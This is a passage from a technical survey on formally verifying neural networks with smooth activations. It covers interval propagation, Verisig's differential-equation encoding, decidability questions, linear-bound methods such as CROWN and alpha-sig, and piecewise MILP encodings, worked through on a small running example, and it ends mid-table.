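- Forward: keep only the part of [c, d] that lies in [σ(l), σ(u)].
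- Backward: keep only the part of [l, u] that lies in [σ⁻¹(c), σ⁻¹(d)], where σ⁻¹(a) = −ln(1/a − 1).

The inverse σ⁻¹ is defined only between 0 and 1, so the propagator sets it to −∞ at or below 0 and to +∞ at or above 1. If the only known bound on a is a ≤ 1, the backward step puts no upper limit on z, which is correct because every z satisfies a ≤ 1.

Computers cannot represent most real numbers exactly, so the propagator rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up to the next floating-point number. This makes the intervals slightly too wide but never removes a true solution. A compositional encoding needs the same outward rounding at every step of the chain, so its intervals can be a little wider.

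Apart from rounding, the dedicated propagator gives the same bounds as the chain. It takes one call instead of one for each operation, and Grundt and colleagues found it at least as fast in their first comparison. But someone has to write and check new solver code for every activation function. This is easy for tanh because it is also increasing and has the inverse ½ ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)).

SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), takes more care because it is not monotonic. It falls to a minimum of about −0.278 at z ≈ −1.28, then rises. A forward step must check whether the input interval contains that minimum. A backward step may have to return two separate ranges, because each output between −0.278 and 0 comes from two different inputs. For example, the output −0.2 occurs at both z ≈ −2.40 and z ≈ −0.54.

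### The same function, written differently

Interval arithmetic can be loose on formulas for activations, just as it is on x + (−x). The computed range is exact if the formula is built from continuous operations and each variable occurs only once, but it may be too wide if a variable is repeated.

The table shows the effect for inputs between −1 and 1. Several of the formulas come from published work. Isac and colleagues write the sigmoid with two exponentials and tanh with four. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines tanh using e²ˣ and GELU using the error function erf, which comes from the normal distribution.

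| Function | Formula | Computed range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | [0.269, 0.731] | [0.269, 0.731] |
| Sigmoid | eˣ / (eˣ + 1) | [0.099, 1.987] | [0.269, 0.731] |
| Tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | [−3.19, 3.19] | [−0.762, 0.762] |
| Tanh | (e²ˣ − 1) / (e²ˣ + 1) | [−0.762, 5.63] | [−0.762, 0.762] |
| Tanh | 2σ(2x) − 1 | [−0.762, 0.762] | [−0.762, 0.762] |
| SiLU | x · σ(x) | [−0.731, 0.731] | [−0.269, 0.731] |
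| GELU | x · ½(1 + erf(x/√2)) | [−0.841, 0.841] | [−0.170, 0.841] |

For x in [-1, 1], eˣ and e⁻ˣ in the four-exponential version of tanh each lie in [0.368, 2.718]. The numerator can therefore be as large as 2.350 and the denominator as small as 0.736, which gives an upper bound of 3.19 on their quotient. No single input produces this value, because the numerator is largest at x = 1 and the denominator is smallest at x = 0. A solver that relied on these bounds would have to consider outputs up to 3.19, even though tanh never exceeds 1.

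Isac and colleagues use their formulas in a proof about decidability, where loose intervals don't matter. In a solver, writing tanh as 2σ(2x) − 1, or equivalently 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1), is better because x then occurs only once, which gives tighter intervals. If the formula cannot be changed, adding the constraint −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 helps but leaves the range wider than necessary.

SiLU and GELU are harder to repair because x also appears outside the sigmoid or error function. For SiLU, the computed lower bound of −0.731 comes from multiplying x = −1 by σ(1), while the true minimum is −0.269. Splitting the input range into two equal pieces raises the bound to −0.5, four pieces raise it to −0.378, and eight to −0.321. Each doubling of the number of pieces roughly halves the error. A dedicated propagator would compute the exact range without splitting.

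### Splitting the running example

A better formula for the activation cannot remove repetition between neurons, such as the shared x that loosens the bound in the running example. The simplest way to prove that y never exceeds 0.32 is to split the range of z₁ until the bound is low enough on every piece.

Since z₂ = z₁ − 1, the upper bound for y on a piece [l, u] of the range of z₁ is σ(u) − σ(l − 1). On the whole range [−2, 2] this is 0.833. The halves [−2, 0] and [0, 2] give 0.453 and 0.612, so both need further splitting. Halving every piece whose bound is still above 0.32 ends with nine pieces:

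| Piece of z₁ | Upper bound for y |
|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | 0.222 |
| [−1, −0.5] | 0.258 |
| [−0.5, 0] | 0.318 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.293 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.302 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.302 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.293 |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.318 |
| [1.5, 2] | 0.258 |

No piece allows an output above 0.32, so the property holds. The search takes 17 interval evaluations, nine for these pieces and eight for the larger ones that needed splitting. The pieces are smallest around z₁ = 0.5, where the true output is highest.

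The number of pieces needed depends on how close the claimed bound is to the true maximum, 0.2449. A piece centered on z₁ = 0.5 can be up to 0.33 wide in a proof of the 0.32 bound, but only 0.022 wide in a proof of a 0.25 bound.

Backward propagation can make splitting unnecessary here if the solver repeats it, starting each pass from the range that the last one left:

| Passes completed | Range left for z₁ | Upper bound for y |
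|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | 0.833 |
| 1 | [−0.543, 1.244] | 0.600 |
| 2 | [−0.016, 0.825] | 0.429 |
| 3 | [0.347, 0.490] | 0.278 |

After three passes, any remaining violation would need z₁ between 0.347 and 0.490, but y cannot exceed 0.278 there. The solver has proved the property without splitting anything.

Propagation works this well because the network has only one input. With more inputs, it often stops narrowing the variables' intervals. Suppose the solver derives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. This excludes half of the input square but does not narrow either interval, since x₁ can still be −1 if x₂ is 1. The solver then has to split the input region, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

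### What general-purpose SMT solvers can handle

A solver with an exponential operator may still be unable to verify sigmoid networks in reasonable time. In 2023, four SMT solvers (MathSAT, cvc5, Z3 and Yices2) had an hour per query to check whether a limited change in sensor readings could move a small network's predictions by more than a set amount. The networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor.

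On 30 queries about ReLU networks, the solvers each finished between 26 and 29. Another 60 queries concerned networks with sigmoid or tanh, which Z3 and Yices2 did not support. Cvc5 supported both functions but finished none of the 60 queries. MathSAT finished consistently only on the smallest networks, which had either one layer of 16 neurons or two layers of 16 and 8.

These queries used the four-exponential formula for tanh. A formula with one exponential might have helped, but MathSAT and cvc5 handle exponentials mainly through straight-line bounds, so the interval results above do not apply directly. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because cvc5 also failed on the sigmoid queries, which used 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z occurs only once. All the solvers ran with default settings, so tuning might improve the results.

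Support for newer activations is even less consistent. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* lists which activations work with ESBMC, a program checker that translates code into SMT formulas. Sigmoid works only through an approximation, and GELU and SiLU do not work. The list covers only ESBMC; iSAT, for example, can express both sigmoid and SiLU exactly because it has multiplication and an exponential operator.

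### The sigmoid as a differential equation

It is also possible to describe the sigmoid exactly without using an exponential. *Verisig* relies on the fact that the sigmoid's slope depends only on its current value: σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). For a fixed pre-activation z, define g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then

g(0) = ½ and dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g)

The sigmoid σ(z) is the value at t = 1 of the solution to g′(t) = z·g(t)·(1 − g(t)) with g(0) = 0.5. The right-hand side uses only multiplication and subtraction. For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.731 at t = 0.5 and 0.881 at t = 1. A similar equation for tanh follows from its derivative, 1 − tanh²(z).

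The whole network becomes a hybrid system, a model that switches between modes and follows different differential equations in each. Each hidden layer has its own mode, in which the layer's pre-activations stay fixed while all its neurons evolve from ½ to their final values. At t = 1, the system computes the next layer's pre-activations from these values, sets the neurons back to ½ and restarts the clock. A network with N neurons per layer needs about 2N continuous variables, however many layers it has, because each layer reuses the previous layer's variables.

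This encoding is useful when a network controls a physical system already described by differential equations, because one tool can then analyze the network and the system together. *Verisig* passes the combined model to Flow*, a program that encloses all possible trajectories in sets built from polynomials with error bounds. Although the encoding is exact, the enclosures are approximate, so a proof may fail only because they were too loose.

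One test used Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. *Verisig* proved that the car would reach the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof split this range into 12 parts, which took between 465 and 1,424 seconds each. The proof failed for starting positions between −0.60 and −0.59, where the property is false because starting at −0.60 gives a reward of 88. In a second test, *Verisig* proved that a network-controlled quadrotor would stay within 0.32 meters of its planned path. That proof had 16 parts, and the slowest took almost an hour.

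*Verisig* was also compared with a MILP encoding that approximates each sigmoid with line segments. At similar precision, the MILP encoding was faster on small networks and on networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while *Verisig*'s grew linearly.

### Does an exact method always finish?

For a network with one hidden layer, a change of variables can remove the exponential function altogether. In the running example, let w = e⁻ˣ. Then exp(−z₁) = w² and exp(−z₂) = e · w², and the search for a violation becomes

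- a₁(1 + w²) = 1
- a₂(1 + e · w²) = 1
- a₁ − a₂ > 0.32
- 1/e ≤ w ≤ e

Only polynomials and the constant e remain. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only polynomials with rational coefficients. *Verisig*'s decidability proof uses this idea, first rescaling the inputs so that fractional weights become whole-number powers.

To deal with constants such as e, the theorem assumes that certain numbers are rational, including e raised to each neuron's bias. The running example does not satisfy this assumption, and neither does any network with a nonzero rational bias, because e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational. *Verisig* calls the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can satisfy it, but a proof about the changed network does not automatically apply to the original.

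When the weights, biases and input bounds are all rational, a standard argument makes the assumption unnecessary. The constants are then all whole-number powers of c = e^(1/q), for some whole number q. Tarski's method reduces the question to whether certain polynomials in c with rational coefficients are positive, negative or zero. Since c is transcendental, such a polynomial is zero only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing c to enough digits reveals the sign. The running example is therefore decidable without the assumption.

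The change of variables fails with a second hidden layer, which requires the exponential of an expression containing a₁ = 1 / (1 + w²). Replacing x with w turns exponentials of x into powers of w, but the exponentials of a₁ remain.

Isac and colleagues proved that the general question is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. One direction of the proof is simple, since each activation can be replaced with its formula in terms of exponentials. The other direction requires expressing multiplication and the exponential function using activations and linear constraints. For example, the logarithmic activation τ(z) = ln(ReLU(z) + 1) can be used to express multiplication. If a, b and c are at least 0 and τ(c) = τ(a) + τ(b), then 1 + c = (1 + a)(1 + b), so c − a − b equals the product ab.

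A verification query concerns only whether some input exists, whereas Tarski's problem also covers statements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". Isac and colleagues connect the two using a known theorem that every such statement about the real exponential has an equivalent form using only "there exists". Their result concerns networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and τ, so it leaves open whether networks with only sigmoid neurons are easier.

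The main obstacle is deciding whether two quantities are exactly equal. Computing enough digits of an expression built from exponentials will eventually show if it is nonzero, but can never confirm that it is zero. Schanuel's conjecture states that if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then those numbers and their exponentials together include at least n numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients among themselves. If the conjecture is true, then roughly speaking, any exact equality has an algebraic reason that an algorithm could find.

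Both problems still appear to be open. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new proof that Schanuel's conjecture implies decidability. They showed that, if the conjecture holds, a specific set of axioms settles every statement about the real exponential. An algorithm can then decide any such statement by listing proofs from these axioms until it finds a proof of the statement or its negation. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes decidability as a conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still assumed Schanuel's conjecture without proof in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, and Bournez and colleagues wrote that exact verification with smooth activations depends on contested hypotheses.

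For most practical properties, this uncertainty matters less than running time. If the true output stays outside the forbidden region by any positive margin, splitting the input range finely enough will eventually prove the property, given sufficiently precise arithmetic. Properties with no margin are harder: the maximum output of the running example is exactly tanh(¼), and interval methods cannot prove that y never exceeds this value. Propagation narrows the range of z₁ toward 0.5 but never empties it, so in practice a solver eventually stops with a candidate solution.

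### Allowing a small error

The δ-complete procedures of Gao, Avigad and Clarke avoid this problem by giving up exact equality. The SMT solver dReal uses this approach with interval constraint propagation. It accepts exponentials and other smooth functions, and the user chooses the tolerance δ. Only its "unsatisfiable" answers are conclusive, since a "δ-satisfiable" answer does not establish whether the property holds.

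The tolerance applies to every constraint, so errors can add up. In the running example, loosening the equations for z₁ and z₂ by δ changes the output by at most 0.5δ in total, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. Loosening the equations for a₁, a₂ and y adds at most 3δ, and loosening y > 0.32 adds another δ. The total is 4.5δ, and the true maximum is 0.075 below the limit, so a tolerance of 0.01 is small enough to force the answer "unsatisfiable". With a tolerance of 0.02, this calculation no longer guarantees a proof, and the solver might return "δ-satisfiable" even though the property holds. In deeper networks, large weights can amplify the errors from one layer to the next, so δ may have to be much smaller than the margin at the output.

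*Verisig* shows that its hybrid-system version of the problem is also decidable in this sense, for networks of any depth. The tool dReach provides the corresponding guarantee, but the case studies used Flow* because it scaled better.

Bournez and colleagues apply their tolerance only to the network's final output. Their NP-completeness result for smooth activations holds even if no layer has more than six neurons. It covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU (also called Swish) and any other continuous, non-polynomial activation that has a nonzero slope somewhere and meets mild conditions on how efficiently it can be computed.

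## Replacing smooth activations with boxes or lines

An approximating encoding can avoid exponentials by replacing the activation's exact curve with a region that contains it. If the region has straight edges, any linear solver can handle it.

### Boxes

The sigmoid always rises, so its values at two points bound it everywhere in between. To build a box encoding, choose breakpoints c₀ < c₁ < … < cₙ that cover the neuron's pre-activation range, and add one implication per box:

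if cᵢ₋₁ ≤ z ≤ cᵢ, then σ(cᵢ₋₁) ≤ a ≤ σ(cᵢ)

Albarghouthi extends this scheme to all monotonic functions. For a decreasing function, the upper and lower bounds on *a* swap. SiLU decreases and then increases, so the box containing its minimum must use that minimum as its lower bound. SMT solvers accept the implications directly. A MILP needs a binary variable for each box and a constraint that exactly one of these variables equals 1.

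In the running example, z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [−3, 1]. Dividing both ranges into equal boxes gives these bounds on the output y, which should never exceed 0.32:

| Box width | Boxes per neuron | Upper bound for y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.354 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 0.302 |
| 0.125 | 32 | 0.274 |

With eight boxes per neuron, the solver can return x = 0.2 as a counterexample. At this input, z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = −0.6, and the boxes allow a₁ = 0.622 and a₂ = 0.269, which gives y = 0.354. The real network outputs 0.244 there, so the counterexample is spurious. With 16 boxes, the solver proves the property.

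Precision improves slowly as the boxes get narrower. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so a box of width w is at most w/4 high, and halving the width only halves the height. Using more boxes also increases the number of cases. With sixteen boxes per neuron, n neurons have 16ⁿ combinations, although the weighted sums rule out many of them. In the example, z₂ is always z₁ − 1, so only 16 of the 256 combinations can occur.

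Making all the boxes equally wide uses more of them than necessary where the curve is nearly flat. Nine boxes per neuron are enough to prove the property if they follow the nine pieces used in the proof by splitting, with the boxes for z₂ shifted down by 1. In a larger network, it is harder to guess where narrow boxes would work best.

### One line above and one below

Within a box, the encoding ignores that a rises with z. Two sloping lines can capture this:

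αz + β ≤ a ≤ α′z + β′ for every z in [l, u]

Which lines are valid depends on how the curve bends. The second derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). As *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) points out, the sign of this derivative makes the curve convex below zero and concave above it. If the whole input range lies below zero, the chord joining the ends of the curve over that range is a valid upper line, and every tangent is a valid lower line. If it lies above zero, the chord is a valid lower line and every tangent is a valid upper line.

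A range that includes zero takes more work. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, worked out which upper line leaves the smallest area between itself and an S-shaped curve:

1. Use the chord if it is no steeper than the curve is at u.
2. Otherwise, use the tangent at the midpoint (l + u)/2, provided that it does not fall below the curve at l.
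3. If that fails too, use the tangent that passes through the curve's left endpoint.

The rules for the lower line are the mirror image. The rules use the midpoint because the area under a straight line equals the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint. No valid upper line can be below the curve at that point, and the midpoint tangent touches the curve there, so no valid upper line has less area under it than this tangent.

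The third rule has no closed formula, so the verifier VeriNet, which implements these rules, finds the tangent iteratively. Starting at u, it repeatedly computes the slope of the line from the left endpoint to the current point and moves to the point where the curve has that slope. For z₁ in the running example, the touching points are 2, 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917. Apart from rounding, the tangent at each point is a valid upper line, so stopping early gives a somewhat looser bound that is still sound.

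The first neuron of the example needs the third rule for its upper line. The chord fails because its slope, 0.190, is greater than the curve's slope at z₁ = 2, which is 0.105. The midpoint tangent, ½ + z₁/4, fails because it equals 0 at z₁ = −2, where the sigmoid is 0.119. The third rule gives the upper line 0.2041z₁ + 0.5273. For the second neuron's lower line, the midpoint tangent is valid. It touches the curve at z₂ = −1 and has the equation 0.1966z₂ + 0.4656.

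### Carrying the lines back through the layers

To bound the output, start with the output formula and work backward. Replace each activation with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative. In the example, y = a₁ − a₂, so

y ≤ (0.2041z₁ + 0.5273) − (0.1966z₂ + 0.4656)

Substituting z₁ = 2x and z₂ = 2x − 1 turns this into y ≤ 0.015x + 0.258. Since x is at most 1, y is at most 0.273, which proves the property. The calculation needs no splitting or solver, and its bound is about as tight as the one from 32 boxes per neuron. The bound is tight because the terms 0.408x and −0.393x remain until the end and almost cancel. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it replaces each activation with a constant before subtracting.

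In a deeper network, the same two steps repeat for every layer until only the network's inputs remain. This procedure, called back-substitution, is at the core of CROWN (Huan Zhang et al., 2018) and DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh et al., 2019). CROWN starts from linear bounds on each function, whereas DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation, a general theory of approximating programs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls back-substitution "symbolic bound tightening".

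Affine and convolutional layers add no error, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes, so all the imprecision comes from the activations. Bounding activations with lines also works for ReLU, but the method allows only one lower line, and ReLU's triangle relaxation has two lower sides. The verifier therefore picks a single lower line αz, with α between 0 and 1.

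Back-substitution takes little computation because each activation has exactly two bounds. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) states that, under mild conditions, back-substitution computes the same result as an LP solver would on the same lines, but much faster. The lines for a layer depend on the range of its pre-activations, so each layer needs its own pass back to the input, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of layers. Each step consists mostly of a matrix multiplication and a choice based on signs, which graphics processors handle well and can do for many neurons at once.

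### How the error grows with depth

VeriNet instead works forward through the network. For each neuron, it keeps one linear equation that assumes every earlier neuron follows its lower line. A separate matrix records how much that equation could change if a given earlier neuron followed its upper line, so errors can be traced to individual neurons. Each layer multiplies the existing errors by the slopes of its lines and by the next weights, then adds a new error for each of its neurons. Large weights can therefore magnify an error from an early layer many times.

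A wide range in one layer also forces looser lines in the next. The table shows the vertical distance between the smallest-area lines for three ranges of z:

| Range of z | Gap between the lines |
|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.009 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.055 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.199 |

Doubling the range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] makes the gap about six times as large. Loose lines in one layer make the ranges in the next layer too wide, which makes the lines there even looser.

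This makes line methods effective for small input regions but weak for large ones. In *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran CROWN on a convolutional sigmoid network that classifies small color photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.0039, about one of 255 brightness levels, CROWN proved that the classification was stable for 39 of 100 images. That number fell to 29 at twice the change, 13 at four times and zero at eight times. Some of the failed proofs may reflect real weaknesses in the network, because larger changes also make it easier to fool.

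### Why the tightest line for one neuron can be wrong for the network

Smallest area is only one way to define a tight line. CROWN's basic rule for a range that includes zero uses lines that pass through one end of the curve and touch it elsewhere. Another option is to take the tangents at the two ends of the range. All of these lines are valid, but they give very different results in the running example:

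| Lines | Upper line for a₁ | Lower line for a₂ | Upper bound for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (intervals) | 0.8808 | 0.0474 | 0.833 |
| Tangents at the ends | 0.1050z₁ + 0.6708 | 0.0452z₂ + 0.1830 | 0.653 |
| Through one end, touching the curve | 0.2041z₁ + 0.5273 | 0.2357z₂ + 0.4954 | 0.331 |
| Smallest area | 0.2041z₁ + 0.5273 | 0.1966z₂ + 0.4656 | 0.273 |
| Best pair for this output | 0.2041z₁ + 0.5273 | 0.2041z₂ + 0.4727 | 0.259 |

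Only the last two prove that y stays below 0.32. The end tangents fail even though they bound each neuron's own output exactly. At z₁ = 2, their upper line equals the sigmoid's true value of 0.881, while the smallest-area line reaches 0.935, well above the neuron's maximum output. The smallest-area line still gives a tighter bound on y because its slope almost matches that of the other neuron's line, so the two nearly cancel. In the best pair, the slopes are equal, so the lower line leaves slightly more area than necessary but the bound on y is tighter still.

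End tangents sometimes give tighter bounds than smallest-area lines. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, one applied to x₁ + x₂ and the other to x₁ − x₂. The property to verify is that one output stays positive. Smallest-area lines bound this output between −0.079 and 6.073, which is too loose to prove the property. End tangents bound it between 0.177 and 5.817, which proves it. The best possible lines, a mixture of both kinds, give a range from 0.307 to 5.693.

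Zhang and colleagues also compared the line rules of three verifiers, VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks. They measured how large a pixel change each rule could prove harmless, using up to 100 images per network. VeriNet's rule had the highest average on 13 networks and DeepCert's on the other seven, but the two averages never differed by more than about 3%.

They then proved that end tangents, together with the chord where it is valid, are optimal for networks in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. In such a network, a single corner of the input range maximizes every neuron at once, so a line that is exact at the end of a neuron's range adds no error at that corner. But interval arithmetic is already exact for each output for the same reason, so these networks are already easy to verify.

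On 22 sigmoid networks of this kind, the new rule proved larger changes harmless than all three competitors did, with average gains between 2.5% and 96%. The paper's headline figure of 251% refers to the spread of results across images, not their average. Among ordinary networks, which have both positive and negative weights, the rule did better on all 11 convolutional ones but about 10% worse than VeriNet and DeepCert on the nine fully connected ones.

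### Tuning the lines for the whole network

A verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound on the output instead of setting them by a fixed rule. Every valid choice of lines yields a correct bound, so the search can stop at any time. Zhang and colleagues show that the search is a convex problem for networks with one hidden layer, so gradient descent can find the best lines. With more layers the problem is not convex, because the lines in one layer change the ranges in the next.

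The search needs a quick way to find a valid line for any slope. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived a formula for this. The sigmoid has slope α at two points, t and −t, where

t = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1)

The upper line with slope α touches the curve at t, so its intercept is σ(t) − αt. The lower line touches at −t and has intercept σ(−t) + αt. For the upper line of z₁ in the running example, every slope between 0.105 and 0.204 is valid. The α-sig method computes these limits for every neuron, then adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, resetting any slope that leaves its allowed range.

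Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also tunes its lines, on random networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each. Both methods ran for 300 iterations. α-sig was 8 times as fast on the largest networks and 360 times as fast on the smallest. With 500 or more neurons per layer, its bounds were always tighter than α-CROWN's, but never by much more than 1%. On small networks, they were sometimes more than 30% looser.

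The likely reason is that α-sig started from interval bounds on the pre-activations, whereas α-CROWN computed better bounds. Without good bounds, even the best lines for each neuron are loose. The speedup may also be smaller in a fair comparison, because better bounds take time to compute. The networks were random, so the experiment does not show how either method performs on trained ones.

König and colleagues kept CROWN's line rules but replaced the binary search it normally uses to find the touching points. Their version starts every neuron at the same point and multiplies that point by a fixed factor until the line is valid. For each image, an automatic configuration tool tried 150 settings of the starting point and the factor, and kept the one that gave the highest lower bound on the network's output. The image counts as certified if this bound is above zero.

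Across 16 combinations of network and perturbation size, the average bound improved by 25%, but the number of certified cases rose only from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. The largest improvement, 184%, raised an average bound from −15.6 to −5.5, still far below zero, and certified one extra image. The gains matter most for images that were already close to certification.

### GELU, SiLU and softmax

The rules for S-shaped functions do not fit GELU or SiLU, which dip on the negative side. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave elsewhere. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses this to build bounding lines from chords and adjustable tangents, with separate cases for input ranges that cross one or both of these points. Before any tuning, these lines give significantly tighter bounds than an earlier GELU relaxation.

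Working out such cases for every new activation takes a lot of effort. Kern and colleagues avoid most of it with SLiR, which takes a line of a chosen slope and shifts it up or down until it just touches the curve. For any slope m, the upper line is mz + b, where b is the largest value of f(z) − mz on the range. The lower line uses the smallest value instead.

For SiLU on [−1, 1] with slope ½, the difference SiLU(z) − z/2 ranges from 0 at z = 0 to 0.231 at z = ±1, so SiLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.231. With slope 0, the same calculation gives the exact output range, [−0.269, 0.731]. Which slope is better depends on the rest of the network.

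The largest and smallest values can occur only at the ends of the range or where the curve's slope equals m. For sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives these points. For functions without such a formula, SLiR encloses the curve once between two chains of line segments, using a known limit on how fast the function can change. It can then test a new slope by checking only the ends of the segments. Several earlier methods had to re-prove that the line was valid whenever the slope changed, which made tuning too slow.

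SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. This is the largest gain in the experiments, so it does not indicate the gain for a typical network. SLiR also needs 154 lines of code for a set of activations that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, depends on several inputs at once, so a pair of lines in one variable cannot bound it directly. One solution is to write it as a combination of simpler functions. The probability of class i is

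1 / (e^(x₁ − xᵢ) + … + e^(xₙ − xᵢ))

This formula uses only weighted sums, exponentials and one reciprocal. With two classes, it reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. The exponential is convex everywhere and the reciprocal is convex for positive numbers, so a chord bounds each from above and any tangent bounds it from below. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses such pairs of lines for the one-variable functions inside transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Kern and colleagues point out that splitting a function into parts can take more computation and can loosen the bounds, because each part adds its own error.

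### Several segments in a MILP

An encoding can follow the curve more closely by dividing the input range into segments and using a separate chord on each. On a segment of width h, the chord differs from a smooth function by at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative. For the sigmoid, this is at most about 0.012h². Halving the width of the segments therefore cuts the error bound to a quarter, whereas halving the width of boxes only cuts it in half.

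The encoding stays sound if it includes this error. It sets a = p(z) + e, where p is the chain of chords and e can be anything between −ε and ε. With equal segments, the running example gives

| Segments per neuron | Error ε | Binary variables per neuron | Upper bound for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0120 | 3 | 0.255 |
| 8 | 0.0030 | 7 | 0.251 |
| 16 | 0.0008 | 15 | 0.246 |

The maximum of y is 0.245, so y never exceeds 0.25. No single pair of lines over the full range can prove this, since the best pair gives an upper bound of 0.259, but 16 segments per neuron can.

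The binary variables come from rewriting the chain with ReLUs. The chain equals a straight line plus, for each bend at position c, the change in slope times ReLU(z − c). A chain of k segments has k − 1 bends, so it needs k − 1 ReLUs, each with one binary variable in the big-M encoding. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that this works for every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable, so any ReLU verifier can be used once segments have replaced the activations. Other MILP formulations need fewer binary variables, roughly log₂ k per neuron, but the solver still has to distinguish the same k cases.

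With eight segments per neuron, a network with 500 neurons needs up to 3,500 binary variables. Extra segments are also a problem for back-substitution. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the number of constraints would grow exponentially from layer to layer, so most scalable methods use one line above the activation and one below.

Schwartz and colleagues show that the error of the whole network is at most a weighted sum of the errors at its neurons, so neurons with more influence on the output should get more segments. If each neuron's error falls with the square of its number of segments, the ideal number grows with the cube root of the neuron's weight in this sum. For example, a neuron with eight times the weight of another should get about twice as many segments.

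The method first computes the best placement of 1, 2, 3 or more segments for each activation, and the error each placement leaves. It then divides a fixed total number of segments among the neurons to minimize the weighted error. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves this one quickly enough when the total number of segments is moderate.

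Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions during training, usually as splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces). About five segments are enough to approximate sigmoid or tanh well, but such fixed schemes fail for learned curves. On networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, the optimized placement always gave narrower output ranges than dividing the segments equally among the activations, in roughly the same total time. For small networks, computing the placement can take up much of that time, but later queries about the same network can reuse it.

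### Substitutes that do not enclose the function

Some encodings replace the activation with a similar function and leave out the approximation error. Examples are hard tanh in place of tanh and the two-decimal lookup table for the sigmoid in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020). A proof about the modified network applies to the original only if the constraints include a bound on the difference between the two functions.

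Adding the error can loosen the bound too much for a proof to succeed. With the cut-off line ½ + z/4 that gave a false proof earlier, the running example never outputs more than 0.25, which is below the limit of 0.32. But the line differs from the sigmoid by up to 0.119, at z = −2 and z = 2. Allowing for this error at both neurons raises the bound to 0.25 + 2 × 0.119 = 0.488, so the proof fails because the bound exceeds the limit.

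The largest difference between hard tanh and tanh is 0.238, at z = −1 and z = 1. The constraint a = hardtanh(z) + e, with e between −0.239 and 0.239, is therefore a sound encoding of tanh, but it is loose because the same margin applies near zero, where the two functions almost coincide. Adding a few segments near the corners reduces the margin considerably.

A substitute without an error bound can still help find violations, as long as someone checks each candidate on the real network. The regression networks in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* needed no substitute, because their output layers used hard tanh from the start.

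## Refining an approximation that is too loose

An approximating encoding that is too loose can lead the solver to a spurious counterexample. The verifier then has to tighten the encoding and search again. It can use smaller boxes, split the problem into parts and recompute the lines for each, or add constraints that link several neurons.

### Testing a counterexample

To test the solver's solution, the verifier runs the real network on the solution's input values and ignores the other variables. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is real and the search is over, no matter how crude the encoding was. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, but a real violation may still exist elsewhere, so the question remains open.

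In the running example, eight boxes per neuron led to a spurious counterexample at x = 0.2. Comparing the solver's values with the real ones shows where the error comes from:

| Neuron | Solver's value | Real value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
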